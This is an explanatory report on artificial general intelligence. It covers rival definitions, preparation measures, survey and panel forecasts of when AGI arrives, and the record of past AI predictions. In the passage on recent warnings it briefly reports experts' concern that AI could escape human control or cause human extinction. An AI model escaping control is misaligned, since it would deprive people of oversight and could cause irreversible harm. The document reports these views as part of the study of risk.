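# Preparing for AI that matches humans across many domains

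## What "human-level" means and what there is to prepare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at or above human level across most kinds of work. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the next century. Forecasters disagree partly about the technology and partly about what counts as its arrival: which humans the AI has to match, on which tasks, at what cost, and whether it must be in use or merely exist.

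Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

### Narrow and general systems

For most of its history, AI was narrow, meaning that each program did one job. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, both at a level few or no people can match, but neither could draft a letter. A domain-general system can take on a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers never planned for. Large language models are the closest so far. A company builds one by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting how a text continues. The company then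 trains it further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions. All of this training uses compute, which means processing power and the hardware that supplies it.

People rarely use a model on its own. Developers add standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, and ways of acting on a computer. A system that carries a task through many steps with little human direction is called an agent. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the model together with these additions, since that is what people will use. They concede that, awkwardly, the measured intelligence then depends on the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

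Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that models often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may have already seen the answers.

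AI capability is usually called jagged because a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find no harder. In a 2023 field experiment, management consultants who used AI did much better on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident error, so users can infer little about the next answer from a good average.

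Researchers only partly understand why AI competence is uneven. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a network had to predict the next board in a series, where each board contained records. To predict well, the network needed sums computed from the current board and a setting carried over from earlier boards. It learned to predict, but it learned some of the sums better than others, which partly explained its failures.

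### Rival definitions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify how much work counts as "most" or which humans the systems must outperform. In April 2026, the company's chief executive published a newer set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the aim of AGI that benefits all of humanity but does not define the term.

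Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper, raised two objections to OpenAI's wording. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market value. And an economic yardstick implies waiting for deployment, which law or public opinion may hold up for reasons unrelated to what the system can do. Their alternative grades systems against adults who have the relevant skill:

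- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Each grade comes in a narrow and a general version, where "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an "emerging" AGI and found no system that had reached "competent" AGI. They thought "competent" matched many earlier definitions of AGI, and placed OpenAI's definition at the higher grade of "virtuoso". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected to treating generality as yes-or-no and proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

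For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked each researcher to forecast when one of two milestones would be reached. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecasts put the two milestones 69 years apart, though the dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

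Sources also define the labels differently. Language models largely drafted the report by Sarma and colleagues, and people then checked it. The report treats FAOL as a milestone that requires deployment, although the survey question required only that the machines could be built. It also defines HLMI as AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human, an older and much easier standard from Müller and Bostrom.

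The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, wrote a more exact test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes the test, but a footnote makes it somewhat less exact by describing the same milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a term from recent forecasting models, does compare AI with the best people in each field.

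| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, not further specified | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage | Unaided and cheaper; adoption not required |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper; enough that the machines could be built |
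| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| TED-AI, as Sarma and colleagues give it | The best human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | None on cost |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Deployment not required |

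HLMI and FAOL include physical work such as plumbing and nursing, while the last three rows leave it out, and that difference alone could put two forecasts years apart. The share of tasks a definition covers matters at least as much, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. A system can meet a definition based on "most" tasks while it is still too weak at a few to meet one based on "every" task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, infers that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of them. AI may therefore never go through a stage where it is about equal to a person across the board.

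### A score modelled on intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, assigns ten points to each, and breaks them down into narrower tasks, such as recalling yesterday's conversation or folding a shape in the mind. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

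| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

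Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. The scores for memory storage are zero because a model's internal numbers stop changing after training, so it learns nothing lasting from use, as Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Developers work around this by feeding long records of earlier work back into the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

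The total score deserves less weight than the profile of individual scores, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They say they are not directly predicting automation, since they measure general abilities rather than occupational know-how. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not settle whether good answers to prompts are enough.

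These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present them listed nothing newer than GPT-5, although OpenAI alone had released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2026. The 57% score therefore reflects AI as of August 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems. Khoja, a co-author, gave even odds that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had strengthened that view.

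Burnell and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in March 2026, also with ten faculties. It would rank each system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They published profiles of hypothetical systems only, and judged that existing tests don't cover learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) well enough to grade real systems.

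### Capability, deployment and social change

Even when people agree on a definition, "when will AGI arrive?" can mean three things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between (1) when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, (2) when it is deployed in widely used products, and (3) when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. Electric power took decades to raise factory productivity, though software can spread much faster.

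Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. They may both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a system will first be able to do the work, and the economist is predicting when enough employers will have tested it, bought it and reorganised around it to affect job statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's test falls between the two, because a system that a company kept for its own use would not count, however able it was.

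Some dangers do not depend on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could come before or after it, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can do all of AI research unaided. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further and advise policymakers to drop the AGI threshold. They argue that because AI capability is uneven, there will be no clear point at which AGI arrives, and a system could threaten national security yet not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. They recommend that policymakers instead track AI's capacity for expert-level virology, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. That seems right for security, but it helps less with employment, where breadth matters, because an AI that can do one task in an occupation changes the job, while one that can do nearly all of them may replace the worker.

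### What preparing can consist of

Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. Security work protects the rest of society from harms that AI makes easier to cause. Altman's examples are developing countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and using AI models to repair open-source software and critical infrastructure as the models get better at hacking.

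Laws and institutions include safety rules for developers, government staff who can judge a technical claim, and contingency plans like those defence ministries keep for wars they do not expect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written their own frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also pledges in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that pledge requires a definition of AGI and a forecast, and people dispute both.

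Labour and education policy covers retraining, what schools teach, and how people would earn a living if employers needed far fewer of them. Altman writes that governments may need to consider "new economic models". Monitoring, which supports all the other kinds of preparation, means testing models outside the companies that make them, keeping the test questions secret, and tracking how much AI research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues want planners to set triggers in advance, meaning observable events that would force a rethink, such as an AI completing a several-week software project on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

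These measures need not all start at the same time. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. Labour policy would follow observed effects on the economy. They add that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, so it could arrive before much of the slower institutional work is done.

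People disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, how far current systems are from it, and whether to start preparing before either question is settled. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may still want safety research now because it could take decades, and someone who expects it in 2029 may oppose a particular law because they think it targets the wrong kind of system.

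## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most forecasts of human-level AI are the median or average of a group's opinions about dates or probabilities. In forecasts made since the end of 2024, the date by which groups see a 50% chance of human-level AI ranges from 2031 to 2098. The groups contained different people and answered different questions at different times, and changing a question's wording can shift the date more than changing who answers it.

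### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform human workers at every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) or every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of the fourth round, from December 2024. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reported the main figures.

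| Round | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2059, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 2060. The date then moved about 12 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six over that period, but this does not explain the change, because researchers from the original two venues gave much the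 same answers as the rest.

The 50% date also hides how early some of the probability falls. The 2023 respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

Their forecasts for particular skills changed much less than their forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Many of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years off, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers don't seem to have based their earlier date for HLMI on earlier dates for the tasks it would have to do. A year of striking chatbots may instead have changed their sense of how fast the field was progressing.

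### How thousands of answers become one date

Half of the researchers estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first person gives to arrival by year t, and so on for all n people, the combined forecast is

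F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so 2045 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think arrival by then is unlikely.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers using other methods for each step. AI Impacts fits gamma distributions, curves that have only two adjustable numbers and so generally cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, using curves that match every point exactly changed the combined result very little, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

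The choice between mean and median matters more. The mean 2023 forecast for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of firm doubters keeps the average low. Adamczewski instead used the median probability for each year, which gives a more confident forecast, but had very little confidence that this was the better method.

Forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked to give years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference reflects how unsettled their opinions were. The published date combines answers to both versions, which doesn't remove the effect of the question.

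The average forecast conceals wide disagreement. When Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured that average. Readers can easily mistake it for agreement, but it narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree.

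### Why tasks and occupations give such different dates

In every survey round, researchers put full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. In 2024 the gap was 56 years.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question also came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They probably still had that job in mind when they answered the question about all jobs, whereas the phrase "every task" does not bring a particular example to mind. This could explain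 a good part of the gap, though the survey was not designed to separate the possible causes.

In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If each area kept progressing at the same speed, the median researcher's area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI but far from the 93 for FAOL. However, each answer covered only one area, and a machine could not do everything until the last areas reached human level.

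Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled forecast is a compromise between two answers that can hardly both be right. Its main use is to stop people from picking whichever date suits them, which they already do. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and none gave only the later one.

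### Who answered, and who is missing

For the 2024 survey round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

A low response rate distorts a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace argues that the distortion is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, and 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a somewhat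 earlier date.

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts or campaigners are unlikely to have driven the result. It also means that most of the answers are quick guesses, made during a survey of about 15 minutes by people who know the technology but have no training in forecasting.

The most important underrepresented group is researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few of them, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it draws on. These researchers have seen systems that outsiders have not, but many also have money and careers that depend on AI, so including fewer of them removes both information and bias. The 2024 answers are also now two years old.

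### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an accurate record on short-range forecasting questions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI, as the institute defines it, before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

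The 2050 date people quote assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel puts the chance of that at about 80%, so the overall probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5%, assuming a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person.

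The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, not the probability that it would exist. The institute words questions this way so that it can score the answers later, since a vote has a definite result even when the facts are disputed. The forecast therefore depends on both the technology and how readily experts will accept that a system qualifies. The institute's heading for the finding leaves out both the vote and the condition.

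An earlier LEAP question, also about a future vote, had already misled people. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, but it reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by then. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why these quantities differ. In an example adapted from titotal's numbers, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That panelist should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

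At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which had other evidence behind it. titotal accepted that but recommended asking people first for their own view and then separately for their forecast of the panel's view.

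Wave 8 also shows how quickly forecasts about AI go out of date. The institute asked about time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the wave opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the wave closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks of the wave opening.

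Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered the dangers of AI. The institute planned to ask about benefits after that.

### Groups with earlier dates

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) answered a survey before a summit for their field. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the respondents' dates for a 50% chance fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work.

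Their median is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. The definitions do not obviously explain the gap. LEAP's is harder to meet because it requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, but easier because it excludes manual work. Selection is a more likely cause, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers, and the organisers chose whom to invite. But these people may also follow AI more closely than most, and the survey cannot show whether they give early dates because they know more or joined the field because they already expected AGI soon.

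Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and build up a track record. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and had dropped to 2031 by 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates on prediction markets in early 2026 were in the 2030s. Metaculus's long-running question on general AI requires a single system to assemble a model car from instructions, score highly on set tests of knowledge and programming, and pass a long Turing test, in which judges question it and a person and try to tell them apart. An AI that does most office work could still fail on the model car, and passing every test wouldn't guarantee that a system could run an office.

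Two other surveys asked whether today's methods are enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers for a 2025 report, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

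Those last three groups, who think AGI is already here or no more than five years off, make up 66% of the sample, and 52% of the sample think AGI takes a breakthrough. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must hold both views. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it shows that a researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the needed breakthrough soon, so the AAAI result does not imply a long wait.

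### What prominent individuals have said

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an October 2023 interview that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In the spring of 2025, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said it was 5 to 10 years away. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted in May 2023, without much confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years. In October 2023, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. That capability is well beyond most definitions of AGI.

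People who run AI companies generally expect human-level AI sooner than outside experts do. The LEAP report summarised their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also use their predictions to raise money, and they can decide for themselves what counts as success. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

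Other recent statements warn of danger but give no date for AGI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Both evidently think very capable AI could come soon, but an AI could escape human control without being able to do every job, and a 10% risk of extinction within ten years is compatible with many dates for AGI.

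### Where the spread comes from

An older survey helps separate the effects of definition, selection and timing. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the results of Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. People at AGI conferences gave a median even-odds date of 2040, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The median across all four groups was 2040, two years earlier than the AI Impacts figure for 2024. Müller and Bostrom asked about a much easier standard, AI that could do most professions at the level of a typical person, so the similar dates do not show that opinion stood still for a decade.

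| What differs | Source | Gap in even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task or every occupation | AI Impacts, 2024 | 56 years |
| Respondents supply years or probabilities | AI Impacts, 2023, HLMI | 17 years |
| Asked in 2022 or in 2024 | AI Impacts, HLMI | 17 years |
| Safety leaders or LEAP experts | Early 2026, different definitions | 17 years |
| AGI conference attendees or most-cited researchers | Müller and Bostrom | 10 years |
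| Experts or superforecasters | LEAP, 2026 | 3 years |

Question wording produces the largest gap in forecast dates, even among people from the same pool who answered in the same month. Two and a half years of AI progress shifted researchers' forecasts by about as much as the difference between the forecasts of a mixed panel of experts and those of safety specialists. These effects overlap and cannot simply be added together, but they are large enough that a forecast date means little without knowing the question, who answered it and in which month.

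Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works only when people err in different directions, so that their mistakes cancel out. AI researchers read the same news, and their forecasts moved in the same direction after 2022, so their errors are probably not independent. The track record of such groups is a better guide to how far to trust them than the size of the sample.

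Expert opinion is stronger evidence of what informed people consider possible than of when AGI will arrive. Grace argues that even unreliable guesses are useful for this purpose, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. In 2024 the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10%. Public officials who dismiss early AGI as a fringe idea are likewise mistaken about what researchers think, regardless of when AGI arrives.

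Researchers agree more about prioritizing AI safety research than about when AI will match humans across many domains. In 2024, 72% of those surveyed wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. However, Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most did not consider work on one central safety problem more valuable at present than work on other problems in AI. Researchers were far more divided about the pace of development. When asked in 2024 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace.

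## How past predictions about AI turned out

A forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042 can't be checked yet, but many older or narrower predictions can. People who predicted thinking machines, or the end of a profession, mostly named dates that were too early, while recent predictions of AI's scores on particular tests were mostly too low.

### Early optimism and the AI winters

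In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

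Later writers often overstate the early hype. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also listed jobs in which people would keep an advantage, such as some manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained enough errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make his denial believable.

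A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to what the field thought. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half were too early, but the 42% who expected it later may still be right.

Disappointment led to "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists told the US government that machine translation was doing badly, and the government cut its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised, and the British government stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules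 to one narrow job. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, but a second winter followed the boom.

The second AI winter is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because few experts were making them by then. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 most researchers had learned from the earlier failures and stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The promises that failed in the 1980s were commercial ones about narrow programs.

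### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would outperform them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks public predictions, marks this forecast as missed. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country is still short of them. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not how well software could read a scan in 2021, since a hospital with excellent software could still need radiologists for the rest of the job.

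The site had settled five predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code by then. One in five is not a fair measure of AI predictions in general, because the site picks the most prominent ones. It also scores a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that comes true 40 years late.

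### Always 20 years away

According to an old joke, AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this against 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single year. They classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had looked much like the rest. One proposed explanation for the clustering around 20 years is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant without much risk of being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

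The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had probably misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and others appeared in both groups. When Armstrong recounted the predictions by type of person, they still clustered 10 to 25 years ahead, but most strongly among enthusiasts: about 54% of predictions from AGI researchers and 47% from futurists fell in that range, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else.

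The data are also thin. After removing duplicates and other doubtful entries and adding a few predictions, AI Impacts had 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, only six of them from before 1980. People who volunteered predictions in public named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the forecasts came from just three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Above all, the median predicted date was 2030, so most of these predictions haven't failed yet.

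In the AI Impacts surveys, the wait that researchers forecast shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so the predicted date has not simply moved back a year with each passing year. However, 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala warned about. This is a reason to distrust the date's precision, but it doesn't show whether the true date is earlier or later.

Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason to doubt predictions of human-level AI. Experts tend to judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI never get such quick feedback. Forecasts of test scores and company revenue can be checked, often within a year or two.

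### Test scores that came early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted events related to threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of these were about AI test results, and both groups had considered the actual results unlikely.

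| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that then happens. Four such misses in a row look like more than bad luck, although all four depended on the same surge in language models, so they are not independent mistakes. The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less in 2024 than it did, and direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did.

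Forecasters on Metaculus showed a similar split. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions and found that the forecasters had underestimated benchmark results but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The forecasts showed no sign of bias across all the questions. Prieto doubted that some of the overestimated quantities had much to do with AI progress, since one concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

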